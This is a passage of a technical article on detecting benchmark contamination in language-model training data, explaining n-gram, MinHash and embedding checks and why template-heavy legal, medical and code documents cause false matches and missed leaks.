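# Detecting benchmark contamination in domains where all documents look alike

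## What a contamination check compares, and how it can go wrong

Developers use benchmarks to measure what language models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers give to every model in the same way. Each question or task, along with its answer if it has one, is a benchmark item. Models learn from training data, enormous collections of text that come largely from the public web, where many benchmark items also appear. If an item or an equivalent version of it gets into a model's training data, researchers call this contamination, or a leak. Developers look for leaks mainly by comparing the text of benchmark items with the training data. They then remove the matching training documents or the matching benchmark items, which is called decontamination.

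The comparison can fail in two directions, and the US bar exam offers an example of each. The National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Sample NextGen UBE Integrated Question Sets* include a task in which the candidate repairs a draft complaint for a landscaping company whose customer will not pay. The candidate receives some procedural rules of an invented state, Franklin. Franklin's Rule 10(b), on numbering paragraphs, repeats Rule 10(b) of the real Federal Rules of Civil Procedure word for word. Textbooks, court websites and judicial opinions all quote the real rule. Its first sentence has 23 words, so a program that looks for long shared runs of text will match the exam question with those pages, although none of them contains the landscaping dispute or its solution. A model that trained on them has learned some civil procedure, which is what the exam is supposed to test. Wording that many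 unrelated documents share, such as this rule, contract clauses, the headings of medical notes and the licence notices at the top of code files, is template text.

A check can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a question that has been reworded. In a question from the same body's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016), a train has struck a man's car at an unguarded crossing, and the parties disagree about whether it sounded its whistle. A resident of 15 years did not see the accident but will testify that the train always whistles there. Her testimony is admissible as evidence of a routine practice. Suppose a study site retells the problem with a truck driver, a freight line and a neighbour who swears that the horn goes off every time. The retelling might not share even eight consecutive words with the original. A search for matching text would then miss it, although a model trained on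 it would have seen the problem and the answer.

That retelling is invented, but the exposure of bar exam questions is real. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* that models may have trained on historical bar questions, which appear on the open web and in the auxiliary training set of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. For an actual reworded duplicate, we have to turn to programming benchmarks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched the public training data of the open model Olmo 3 for equivalents of items in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution works through a stack of pending elements and reverses the result at the end, while the training document uses a function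 that calls itself, so hardly any lines match.

A leak matters because a score is evidence of ability only if the model had to work the answer out. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on one half of MBPP and tested it on both halves. Training on exact copies raised the score by 17 percentage points on the half in training and by 2 on the other, so most of the gain came from recalling particular items. Training on reworded copies raised the scores by 9 and 7 points respectively, which looks more like practice at a type of exercise. Leaks can also do damage before anyone publishes a score. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the report on a family of NVIDIA models, points out that developers use the same benchmarks to choose among intermediate versions of a model, and that an inflated score can lead them to keep a worse one.

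### Counting shared wording

Most checks start by cutting text into n-grams, also called shingles, which are runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Here are two lease clauses of ten words each.

- The tenant must pay the rent by the fifth day.
- The tenant must pay the rent by the tenth day.

With n = 3, each clause yields eight n-grams, beginning with "the tenant must". The clauses have six of these in common. Each also has two of its own, the ones that include "fifth" or "tenth", which makes ten distinct n-grams in all. Jaccard similarity (J) is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number of distinct n-grams in both texts together:

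J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 6/10 = 0.6

Containment is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other, here 6/8 = 0.75.

The clauses are a same-template pair, meaning they share template text but differ in the content that matters, here the deadline. The sentence "The tenant's rent falls due no later than day five" means the same as the first clause but shares no 3-gram with it, so both measures are zero and the two look unrelated. The same measures make the same-template pair look like a match, even though its clauses contradict each other.

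Jaccard similarity and containment give very different scores when the texts differ greatly in length. If a web page with 1,000 distinct 3-grams includes the whole of the first clause, containment of the clause in the page is 8/8, or 1. Jaccard similarity is 8/1,000, low enough that any program would discard the pair. The same happens when a short exam question appears inside a long page of study notes, so containment is better for finding leaks, and Jaccard similarity is better for finding near-identical documents.

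Either measure needs a threshold, the similarity above which a program flags a pair as a match. Whether 0.6 is high depends on the baseline similarity, which is how similar two unrelated documents in the domain typically are under the same measure. A score of 0.6 would be surprising for two newspaper stories but might be ordinary for two leases that began as the same form.

### Four kinds of check

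The simplest check is exact n-gram lookup, in which a program indexes every n-gram in the benchmark items and scans the training documents for matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open language models, describes a scan of this kind that uses 8-grams and covers 208 benchmarks, and notes that it misses paraphrased or translated items. Other versions measure how much of an item recurs. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for web-scale text, cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and looks up each one. A question counts as clean if less than 20 percent of its strings turn up, dirty if at least 80 percent do, and suspicious if the share falls in between.

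The common form of the rule comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. It marked a benchmark item as possibly leaked if any run of 13 words in it (8 to 12 for some benchmarks with short items) also occurred in the training text. When filtering the training text itself, it ignored 13-word runs that matched more than ten documents, since most of these were "common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate" or similar. This exemption would presumably cover Federal Rule 10(b), which is surely on more than ten web pages, but it would also cover a bar exam question that eleven study sites had copied.

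Variants of the rule remain in use in 2026. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) follows the 13-word version, and *CIDR* (2026), which describes a large collection of industrial source code, calls overlap of 13 tokens the standard procedure for code models. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a training set in 36 languages, uses runs of 8 to 13. Shorter runs catch more altered copies because they survive more editing, but they also catch more template text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 and found that, in almost every case, the longer ones missed items that appeared to have lifted scores. A second check can filter the matches from short runs. In *MeditronFO* (2026), on the training of medical language models, a shared 8-gram only makes a training sample a candidate for removal. The program then aligns the sample with the benchmark question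 token by token, and removes it only if the two differ by no more than a set amount.

Signature comparison addresses a different problem, the number of pairs. C4, one of the web collections examined in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), holds 360 million documents. Comparing every document with every other would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons, and comparing just 10,000 benchmark items with the collection would take 3.6 trillion. A MinHash signature replaces each document with a short list of numbers. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a random-looking number, gives every n-gram a value, and the program keeps only some of the lowest. Documents that share most of their n-grams tend to keep the same values, so the agreement between two signatures estimates the documents' Jaccard similarity. The signature length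 (k) is the number of values in the list.

Even when each document is reduced to a signature, a short list of numbers, there are too many signatures to compare every pair. Banding, or locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), splits each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares only documents that match on at least one full band. These shortcuts introduce errors, including hash collisions, in which two different inputs receive the same hash value.

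Lee and colleagues chose signatures because so much web text is identical except for a few filled-in fields. Their matches include two flight advertisements that differ in little more than the airports, the countries and a month. Matching such texts is useful for thinning out repetitive training data, but it produces false alarms in a search for leaked contracts or patient notes.

Embedding comparison aims to match texts by meaning rather than wording. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. In *How Much are LLMs Contaminated?*, a survey of detection methods, Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe this as more robust to paraphrase than string matching, but note that a suitable threshold is hard to choose. Texts can also be close in meaning without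 being equivalent. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on texts that were near benchmark items but didn't duplicate them, scores hardly changed. They had used embeddings only to shortlist candidates. A language model then judged which were equivalent, and the researchers annotated a sample of 190 by hand. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* similarly uses two similarity signals that take little compute to propose candidates, and a language model to verify them.

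All of this requires access to the training data, which companies often keep secret. Outsiders then have only the model to test. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) sorts the methods by how much access the tester has. A tester who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each token can check whether a benchmark text is suspiciously predictable. If only the model's answers are available, the tester can supply the beginning of an item and see whether the model completes it verbatim, or compare scores on problems from before and after the training data ends. These tests give only indirect evidence of a leak, so the tester has to rule out other explanations, such as newer problems being harder.

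### Counting the errors

A check flags suspected leaks, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flagged match that isn't a leak, like the exam question that quotes Rule 10(b). A false negative is a leak the check misses, like the retold railroad problem. The invented counts below are for a benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 of which have leaked.

| | Leaked | Not leaked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
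| Flagged | 30 | 90 (false positives) | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged matches that are real leaks, here 30 of 120, or 25 percent. Recall is the share of real leaks that the check flags, here 30 of 50, or 60 percent. The check wrongly flags fewer than one in ten clean items, but clean items outnumber leaked ones so heavily that three out of four flags are still false.

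How much each error matters depends on what the check is for. A developer who cleans training data loses little by discarding an uncontaminated document. The check in *CIDR* removed 907 of about 405,000 code files, 380 of them because of one benchmark task whose solution is a generic idiom for splitting a list. *CIDR* acknowledges that most of the removed files probably did not contain copied solutions, but justifies removing them because recall mattered more than precision. Anyone who wants to estimate how much of a benchmark leaked, or to recompute a score without the leaked items, can tolerate fewer false positives. Brown and colleagues' check flagged over 90 percent of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every match they inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. So few items were left unflagged that they could hardly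 compare the score on those items with the score on the full benchmark.

Precision is also easier to measure than recall. With real data, a developer would see only the totals on the right of the table, 120 flagged items and 880 unflagged ones. A person can read the 120 flagged items and work out the precision. But the 20 missed leaks are somewhere among the 880 unflagged items, so measuring recall requires a better check than the one being tested, or leaks planted on purpose.

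## How alike documents are in medicine, law and code

Studies of clinical notes, contracts and source code often report that half or more of the text repeats older text. Most of these studies compared related documents, such as two notes about one patient, two versions of one file, or a contract and the older contract its drafters started from. Baseline similarity, which is the similarity between unrelated documents, is much lower where researchers have measured it.

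Both kinds of similarity can produce matches in a contamination check, but with different consequences. Suppose a benchmark item asks about a patient's hospital stay and includes the doctor's note from the third day. If the training data include the fourth day's note, which repeats most of the third, the match is close to a real leak because a model trained on it has seen the same facts. A match with another patient's note that has the same headings is a false positive. Similarity between related documents therefore doesn't reliably predict how many false positives a check will produce.

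Three studies measured how alike documents are, one in each field. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) compared clinical notes, *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements* (Anderson and Manns, 2016) compared company acquisition contracts, and *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) compared source code.

| Study | What the figure counts | Related documents | Unrelated documents |
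|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Words that line up with a similar sequence in the other note | 29% (same patient) | 2.9% (different patients) |
| Anderson and Manns | Similarity, based on the word edits that turn one agreement into the other | About 50% (an agreement and its model) | About 20% (random pairs) |
| Chopra | Bytes in runs of at least 64 that also occur in the comparison text | 87% (a changed file and its own repository) | 0.5% (an unrelated repository) |

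The rows aren't comparable because the results depend so much on what each researcher counts. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the sentence "Pt developed abd pain and acute cholecystitis" and a second one that differs only in placing "acute" before "abd". The two sentences contain the same words, so a count of shared words gives 100 percent. Sequence alignment, which takes account of word order, gives 73 percent. The sentences share only one of their nine distinct 3-grams, "abd pain and", so their Jaccard similarity is 0.11. A percentage from one of these studies therefore can't be used as the threshold for a check that counts something else.

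### Clinical notes and medical exams

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) is the largest study of repetition in medical records. It covers all 104 million notes that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about nearly two million adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program moved a ten-word window along each note, one word at a time, and marked all ten words as duplicate if the same sequence had already appeared in that patient's record or earlier in the same note. By this count, 50.1 percent of the 33 billion words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0 percent in notes from 2015 to 54.2 percent in those from 2020, and it approached 60 percent in the records with the most notes.

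The program never compared one patient's notes with another's, so the 50.1 percent doesn't measure baseline similarity between patients. Some of the duplicate text does come from templates, though. A heading or stock sentence of ten words or more counts as new in a patient's first note and as duplicate in every later one. Steinkamp and colleagues acknowledge that shared templates may explain part of the overlap between notes by different authors, which made up 45.9 percent of the duplicate text. But the program missed anything a doctor had reworded.

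Older figures are also limited to notes about the same patient. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Wrenn and colleagues, who aligned 1,670 notes line by line. The study found 78 percent repetition in sign-out notes, which a doctor leaves for whoever takes over the shift, and 54 percent in progress notes, which doctors write every day of a hospital stay. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) compared each progress note at two University of Washington hospitals with the previous day's note on the same patient, and found a median similarity of 66 percent. All of these notes used one template, but Payne and colleagues attribute the similarity mainly to copying and pasting, because the most heavily templated sections (allergies, medications and laboratory results) made up only 22 percent of the average note.

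Cohen and colleagues compared notes on different patients at a New York hospital. The patients all had chronic kidney disease and attended the same clinic, which should have made their notes more alike than usual. On average, only 2.9 percent of the words in two patients' notes lined up, and the maximum was 8 percent. The researchers were surprised by how far this fell below the 29 percent for notes on the same patient.

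I would not read the 2.9 percent as the baseline for medical records in general, though.

 

The comparison covered only three types of free-text note, which account for 8,557 of the 22,564 notes in the collection. It left out template-based types, such as radiology and laboratory reports, because they repeat each other by design. Two reports of a normal chest X-ray would presumably score far higher than 8 percent.

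Most well-known medical benchmarks don't contain clinical notes. MedQA consists of licensing exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and MedMCQA of questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. PubMedQA asks about the abstracts of research papers, and OpenAI's HealthBench uses conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. The emrQA benchmark does use clinical notes, and its questions are templates filled with details from hospital records. Both its questions and its documents contain template text.

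Exam questions resemble each other because they tend to open with stock phrasing and then give the facts that decide the answer.

- A 54-year-old man comes to the emergency department because of chest pain.
- A 31-year-old man comes to the emergency department because of a severe headache.

The two patient descriptions share a run of exactly eight words, from "man" to "of". A search for shared 8-grams would flag the pair, but the 13-word rule from the GPT-3 paper would not. If the second patient were a woman, the longest shared run would be seven words and neither search would flag the pair. The similarity of clinical notes has no bearing on these matches, so a developer who wants a baseline for MedQA has to measure it on exam questions.

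### Contracts, statutes and bills

Lawyers usually draft a large contract by editing an older agreement, called a precedent. Anderson and Manns traced this process in 12,407 merger agreements that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1994 and 2014. They compared about 77 million pairs by edit distance, the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. Agreements were most often about 50 percent similar to their precedents. When the same company was buying again, the average similarity was generally over 70 percent.

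As lawyers copy from copies, an agreement grows less like its ancestor, and after ten generations it is hardly more similar to that ancestor than to a random agreement. Anderson and Manns (2019), in *Boiling Down Boilerplate in M&A Agreements*, found that even the wording of standard clauses drifts.

Random pairs of agreements had a mean similarity of 19.5 percent, partly because any two long English texts share words such as "the" and "of". When Anderson and Manns removed the 500 most common words, the mean fell below 8 percent, which is low for documents that all serve the same purpose and contain the same kinds of clause.

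Even when average similarity is low, a contamination check can flag many documents, because it searches a whole collection for the closest matches. In a sample of 50,000 random pairs, 0.5 percent were more than 30 percent similar. At that rate, each agreement in a collection of 12,407 would be more than 30 percent similar to about 60 others, some related to it and some not.

A reader could easily take a figure for related contracts as the baseline. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) cites an estimate that about half the text of the provisions in international company acquisitions changes little or not at all. That share is close to the one Anderson and Manns found for an agreement and its precedent, and more than twice the one they found for random pairs.

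Merger agreements are also unusual in how heavily lawyers rewrite them. At the other extreme, Anderson and Manns describe forms with fixed text and blanks, as consumer contracts often are, where the tenth copy is about as close to the original as the second. Two strangers who sign the same form have unrelated contracts with nearly identical wording, so no single baseline for similarity can fit all contracts.

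*Simplify Your Law* (Coupette, Singh and Spamann, 2021) measured repetition within each title, or subject volume, of the United States Code. Its program replaces repeated phrases with short symbols whenever this makes the text more compact. It shrank the tax title by roughly 30 percent and Title 36, on patriotic organisations and observances, by almost 40 percent. The longest repeated phrase it found in Title 36, about the records an organisation must keep, totals 60 words and punctuation marks and occurs 42 times. The percentages measure repetition within one long text, not similarity between two documents, but the phrase shows that even a run of well over 13 words can be stock wording in a statute.

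Bills have the same problem. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) asked annotators to judge how similar pairs of subsections were and to label template text separately, because it can make subsections from bills with unrelated policies look identical. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) grouped administrative decisions by their embeddings and examined the document at the centre of each group. The great majority of these central documents contained boilerplate. Neither result is a percentage of shared text, so neither can be compared with the 20 percent for merger agreements. That figure also does not apply to court opinions, where judges repeat wording mainly by quoting statutes and earlier decisions.

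Legal benchmarks draw on several of these kinds of text. MMLU's law questions include some from bar exams. In CUAD, models find particular clauses in about 500 commercial contracts from SEC filings, and in MAUD, they answer questions about the terms of public merger agreements. In CaseHOLD, a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the statement that correctly describes the ruling cited in the passage. Some of LegalBench's 162 tasks come from CUAD and MAUD.

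The figures from Anderson and Manns apply most directly to MAUD, since its agreements are of the same type and come from the same public archive. CUAD's contracts also come from that archive, so a training set that includes SEC filings may contain the full contracts from either benchmark without the questions or the lawyers' answers. A contamination check would then find a perfect match with the document, even though the benchmark item had not leaked.

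### Source code

Programmers routinely copy whole files. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files in four programming languages from 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are copies of entire projects. Only 85 million of the files were unique. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), a training set for code models, drew on 137 million repositories containing 51.76 billion files, 5.28 billion of them unique.

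After removing exact copies from permissively licensed code, Kocetkov and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, using a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.85. This removed another 38.6 percent of the files, which held 53.7 percent of the data. According to Chopra, the team compared files by single tokens, so token order made no difference. Later projects mostly use runs of five tokens and a threshold of 0.7. SantaCoder's developers made this change for their code model and removed a further 16 to 20 percent of files.

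These numbers all measure how many files have a close match somewhere in the collection, so none of them is a baseline similarity. In a collection of a million different programs with no text in common, each stored ten times, nine files in ten would be redundant, but two files picked at random would almost never share any text.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, comes closer to separating related from unrelated files. The study compares only the names and constant values in each file, ignoring the keywords and punctuation that all programs in a language share. It covers ten datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies, yet between 4.7 and 68.7 percent of the files were still near-duplicates, depending on the dataset. In a JavaScript dataset, most of these were versions of the same file or configuration files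 with different settings. A Java dataset had more exact copies and boilerplate, and a C# dataset had many automatically generated files.

Allamanis also compared two ways of splitting one large Java dataset into training and test sets. With a random split, about 24.1 percent of the test files would have a near-duplicate in the training set. When each project was kept within a single set, the share fell to 8.9 percent, so most of the duplication was within projects. Some of the remaining duplication may come from different projects that contain the same borrowed library.

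Repetition inside projects matters more now that developers train models on the full history of a repository as well as its latest state. In a random sample of 306 repositories, Chopra found that all the versions of all the files in a typical repository added up to 19 times its current code. In a set of 25 mature repositories, the figure was 89 times. A typical edit changes only a small part of a file, so 87 percent of a changed file already exists in its repository.

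The 0.5 percent for unrelated repositories is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from a side check on 1,495 edits that compared code with only one other repository in the same language, and Chopra kept no log of it. A training set contains millions of repositories, so far more of a file is likely to recur somewhere. Matches also had to be at least 64 bytes long, about 16 tokens, which excludes the short idioms that programmers use everywhere. Chopra cites Gabel and Su, who found that code is largely redundant at the scale of one to seven lines.

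Some longer passages also recur in unrelated projects. The standard notice for the Apache licence is nearly 80 words long, and programmers paste it at the top of many files. Kocetkov and colleagues detected this licence in 3.7 million repositories. Frameworks, which supply the skeleton of a program, also produce repeated text. Every new project in Django, a Python framework for websites, starts with a file called manage.py that is identical except for the project's name.

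How much this affects a check depends on the benchmark. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems that its creators wrote by hand, and MBPP, the benchmark from the Olmo 3 experiment, also consists of short exercises. Many of their solutions are a few lines long, so a common idiom can make up much of an answer. One example is the list-splitting task that led to the removal of 380 files in *CIDR*.

The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 Python repositories. Each consists of a real bug report or request, the repository as it stood at the time, and the fix that the maintainers accepted. Chopra searched the later history of the files involved and found the lines of a typical fix in 18 later versions, all of which contain the answer. The version from just before the fix does not, although it may differ from the fixed file by only a few lines. A similarity score for the whole file would be high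 whether or not the file contained the answer.

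## How signature length and hash collisions produce errors

A program that compares signatures estimates two documents' similarity from a small random sample of their n-grams, so the estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. This can happen often with two leases that began as the same form, but almost never with two unrelated news stories, whose true similarity is far below any sensible threshold.

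### Building a signature

The two lease clauses with the deadlines "fifth day" and "tenth day" share six of their ten distinct 3-grams, so J is 0.6. A program gives each clause a signature of length 4 by applying four hash functions to its 3-grams and keeping the lowest number from each function. The table uses made-up two-digit numbers, but real hash values run into the billions.

| 3-gram | Clause | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
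|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tenant must | both | 71 | 8 | 45 | 62 |
| tenant must pay | both | 34 | 57 | 90 | 13 |
| must pay the | both | 12 | 83 | 66 | 49 |
| pay the rent | both | 88 | 41 | 27 | 95 |
| the rent by | both | 53 | 76 | 38 | 20 |
| rent by the | both | 60 | 19 | 81 | 77 |
| by the fifth | "fifth" only | 47 | 92 | 15 | 58 |
| the fifth day | "fifth" only | 29 | 64 | 73 | 31 |
| by the tenth | "tenth" only | 95 | 33 | 52 | 86 |
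| the tenth day | "tenth" only | 18 | 70 | 99 | 44 |
| Signature of the "fifth" clause | | 12 | 8 | 15 | 13 |
| Signature of the "tenth" clause | | 12 | 8 | 27 | 13 |

The signatures agree at three of the four positions, so the estimate is 0.75, somewhat above the true 0.6. They disagree under Hash 3 because it assigned its lowest number, 15, to "by the fifth", which appears in only one of the clauses.

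The share of agreeing positions estimates J because J is the chance that any one position agrees. Under each hash function, one of the ten 3-grams gets the lowest number, and if the numbers are random, each 3-gram is equally likely to get it. If both clauses contain that 3-gram, it is the lowest in both, and the signatures agree at that position. If only one clause contains it, the other clause has a different lowest number, and the signatures disagree. Six of the ten 3-grams are in both clauses, so the chance of agreement is 6/10, which is J.

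Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) proved this for any two documents and used the method to group 30 million web pages. Each of Broder's signatures consists of up to a few hundred of the lowest numbers from a single hash function, rather than the lowest number from each of many functions. The two kinds of signature produce nearly the same errors when the signature is much shorter than the document.

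The proof assumes that the numbers are random. That assumption is less safe for template text, because many of its n-grams differ by a single character, such as a digit in a date. Broder points out that with the hash function in that study, two strings that differ only in their last letter would get numbers that differ only in their last eight bits. Adding blank characters to the end of each string before hashing solved the problem.

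### How far off the estimate can be

The size of the error follows from treating each position as a coin toss. Score a position 1 if the signatures agree there and 0 if they don't. The average score is J. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared score is also J, and the variance of one score is J − J², or J(1−J). Over k independent positions the variances add up to kJ(1−J). Dividing the total score by k, to turn it into a share, divides the variance by k². This leaves J(1−J)/k, and the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and J, is the square root:

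SE = √(J(1−J)/k)

Sabr Research's *Deduplication at Scale*, a programming tutorial, compares the standard error formula with a simulation. It takes two sets with a similarity of 0.30 and estimates the similarity 400 times, with new hash functions each time. The standard error in the simulation was 0.055 at k = 64, 0.027 at k = 256 and 0.015 at k = 1,024. The formula gives 0.057, 0.029 and 0.014. It gives the same errors for a similarity of 0.70, since J(1−J) is 0.21 in both cases.

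Because k is under the square root, halving the error takes a signature four times as long, so developers tend to use short signatures. Sabr Research puts the usual length at 64 to 256 numbers, and the default in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.deduplication.fuzzy.minhash*, a software module for finding near-duplicates, is 260. Broder thought 100 would be reasonable and 200 more than enough, because even across the entire web, no pair of pages with a true similarity below 0.5 was likely to get an estimate above 0.9. But pairs of documents from one template may have a true similarity less than 0.4 below the threshold, even when there is no contamination.

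### Same-template documents near the threshold

Suppose that unrelated documents from one template have a Jaccard similarity of 0.70 and that a program flags any pair whose estimated similarity is at least 0.80. Random pairs of merger agreements or free-text clinical notes would probably score far below 0.70, but two normal chest X-ray reports or two copies of a consumer contract could easily reach it.

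With k = 64, the program flags a pair if the signatures agree at 52 or more positions, since 51 would be only 79.7 percent. On average a same-template pair agrees at about 45. The number of agreements follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, so the chance of at least m agreements is

P(flag) = Σ C(k, i) Jⁱ (1−J)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of k. The table gives the results for three signature lengths. The last column shows the opposite error, for a real leak with a similarity of 0.85, such as a copied exam question with a few words changed.

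| Signature length (k) | Agreements needed | Innocent pairs flagged (J = 0.70) | False positives per million such documents | Leaks missed (J = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 52 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 15.5% |
| 128 | 103 | 0.51% | 5,100 | 6.4% |
| 256 | 205 | 0.018% | 180 | 1.3% |

If the training data contain a million documents from the template, a single benchmark item would produce about 30,000 false positives at k = 64. Even Broder's 200 numbers would leave about 900. Bringing the average down to one would require a signature of roughly 450 numbers. Storing signatures of that length for ten million documents would take about 36 gigabytes with 64-bit numbers, compared with 10 gigabytes at k = 128.

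None of this is necessary for ordinary text. If two unrelated documents have a similarity of 0.05, the chance that they agree at 52 of 64 positions is about 4 in 10⁵⁶, so no collection is large enough for sampling error to produce even one false positive. A developer who tests a 64-number signature on news articles could reasonably conclude that it produces no false matches, and then get thousands of them on contracts.

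The misses are more frequent than the false positives because the leak is only 0.05 above the threshold, while the innocent pairs are 0.10 below it. At k = 64 the standard error for the leak is 0.045, so an underestimate of just over one standard error is enough to miss it.

The 30,000 false positives are also an average over benchmark items, and the number can vary enormously from item to item. Suppose the item and each training document have 85 distinct n-grams, 70 from the template and 15 of their own. Any two of them share 70 of the 100 distinct n-grams they contain between them, which gives the similarity of 0.70. The program has to use the same hash functions for every document, so the item has one fixed signature. At each position where the number in that signature comes from one of the item's own 15 n-grams, the signature differs from those of all million documents.

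An item can match one of the million documents only if it has template n-grams at 52 or more of its 64 positions. The average is just under 53, and about a third of items have fewer than 52 and so produce no false positives. About one item in twenty has template n-grams at 58 or more positions, and the program flags over 200,000 of the documents for each of these items. Someone who tried the check on only two or three items could therefore badly misjudge its error rate.

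A longer signature helps in all these cases because it brings the estimate closer to the true similarity. But if an innocent pair's true similarity is above the threshold, a longer signature makes a false positive more likely. With J = 0.82, the program flags 64 percent of same-template pairs at k = 64, 81 percent at k = 256 and 95 percent at k = 1,024. A longer signature also makes the program more likely to miss a reworded leak with a similarity of 0.60.

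Many programs use signatures only to find candidates and then compare the texts themselves. Lee and colleagues used signatures of 9,000 numbers, for which the standard error at J = 0.70 is 0.005. They accepted a match only if the similarity by edit distance was also above 0.8. In *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset*, Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues (2017) calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. An exact comparison would reject all 30,000 false positives above, since their true similarity is 0.70. It can't reject the pairs at 0.82 or recover a leak missed in the signature search.

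### Accidental and intended collisions

Programmers use the word "collision" for several events. Three are accidents: different n-grams can receive the same hash value, different signature numbers can become identical when a program shortens them to save space, and different bands of a signature can receive the same hash value when a program condenses each band into a single number. The literature also uses the word when two signatures agree because the documents share an n-gram, which is what MinHash is designed to detect. Only these intended collisions become more frequent as the documents in a domain become more alike.

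| Event | Ordinary text (J = 0.05) | Same-template pair (J = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Some n-grams in the two documents share a 32-bit hash value (1,000 n-grams in each document) | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Different signature numbers match after shortening to one bit (chance per position) | 47.5% | 15% |
| Different bands share a 32-bit hash value (nine bands) | 0.0000002% | 0.0000002% |
| The signatures agree on a shared n-gram (chance per position) | 5% | 70% |

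### Different n-grams with the same hash value

A seven-word n-gram takes 40 to 50 bytes, so programs usually replace it with a 32-bit or 64-bit hash value. Leskovec warns in the lecture slides *Mining Massive Datasets* that two documents could then, in rare cases, seem to share an n-gram when they share only a hash value.

Broder calculated that, with a probability above 99.9 percent, collisions change the Jaccard similarity of two documents by less than the number of distinct n-grams in the two combined, divided by 2^(w−11), where w is the width of the hash in bits. For 2,000 distinct n-grams, the limit is about 0.001 at 32 bits and 0.000004 at the 40 bits that Broder used. The sampling error at k = 64 was 0.057, so even 32 bits are more than enough for comparing two documents. The Python MinHash library datasketch used 32-bit hashes by default for years, and the 64-bit option in NVIDIA's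 module is off by default.

The width matters far more in exact n-gram lookup, which involves vastly more comparisons. The expected number of accidental hits is the number of benchmark n-grams times the number of training n-grams, divided by the number of possible hash values:

accidental hits = M × N / 2ʷ

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a lookup of this kind on 4,027 mathematics problems about wireless communication, generated from research papers. The program loaded the problems' 13-grams, about 311,000 of them distinct, into memory and then read through 12.9 billion 13-grams from a public training set of 1.6 million papers. A problem counted as clean only if it had no hits.

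With 32-bit hashes, the formula gives about 930,000 accidental hits, or roughly 230 per problem, and virtually no problem would have counted as clean. With the 64-bit hashes that Li and colleagues used, it gives 0.0002 accidental hits for the whole benchmark. They found that 3,853 problems, or 95.7 percent, had no hits. Each additional bit halves the expected number of accidental hits. *HyperMinHash* (2017) likewise describes the chance of accidental collision as exponentially small for a sufficiently wide hash. In this audit, 52 bits would have been enough to bring the expected number below one, but there was little reason to use shorter hashes because 311,000 hashes of 64 bits take up only 2.5 megabytes.

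Shenoy and colleagues also chose 64 bits, for their collection of more than 10 million clinical notes. They argue that even a billion documents of 1,000 words each would contain only 10¹² n-grams, far fewer than the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. This comparison doesn't show that there would be no collisions. Any two n-grams can collide, and 10¹² n-grams form about 5 × 10²³ pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

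(10¹²)² / (2 × 2⁶⁴) ≈ 27,000

For the same reason, a room of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. With 64-bit hashes, the first collision becomes likely at around five billion n-grams, far fewer than the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible hash values.

Shenoy and colleagues are still right that 64 bits are enough. The 27,000 colliding pairs involve at most 54,000 of the 10¹² n-grams, or about one in 18 million. The two n-grams in a pair would almost always be in documents with nothing else in common, and one false match among 1,000 n-grams hardly changes the similarity of two notes. Their collection was also much smaller. If each of its 10 million notes has 300 n-grams, the total is three billion, and the expected number of colliding pairs is about 0.24.

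### Shortened signature numbers

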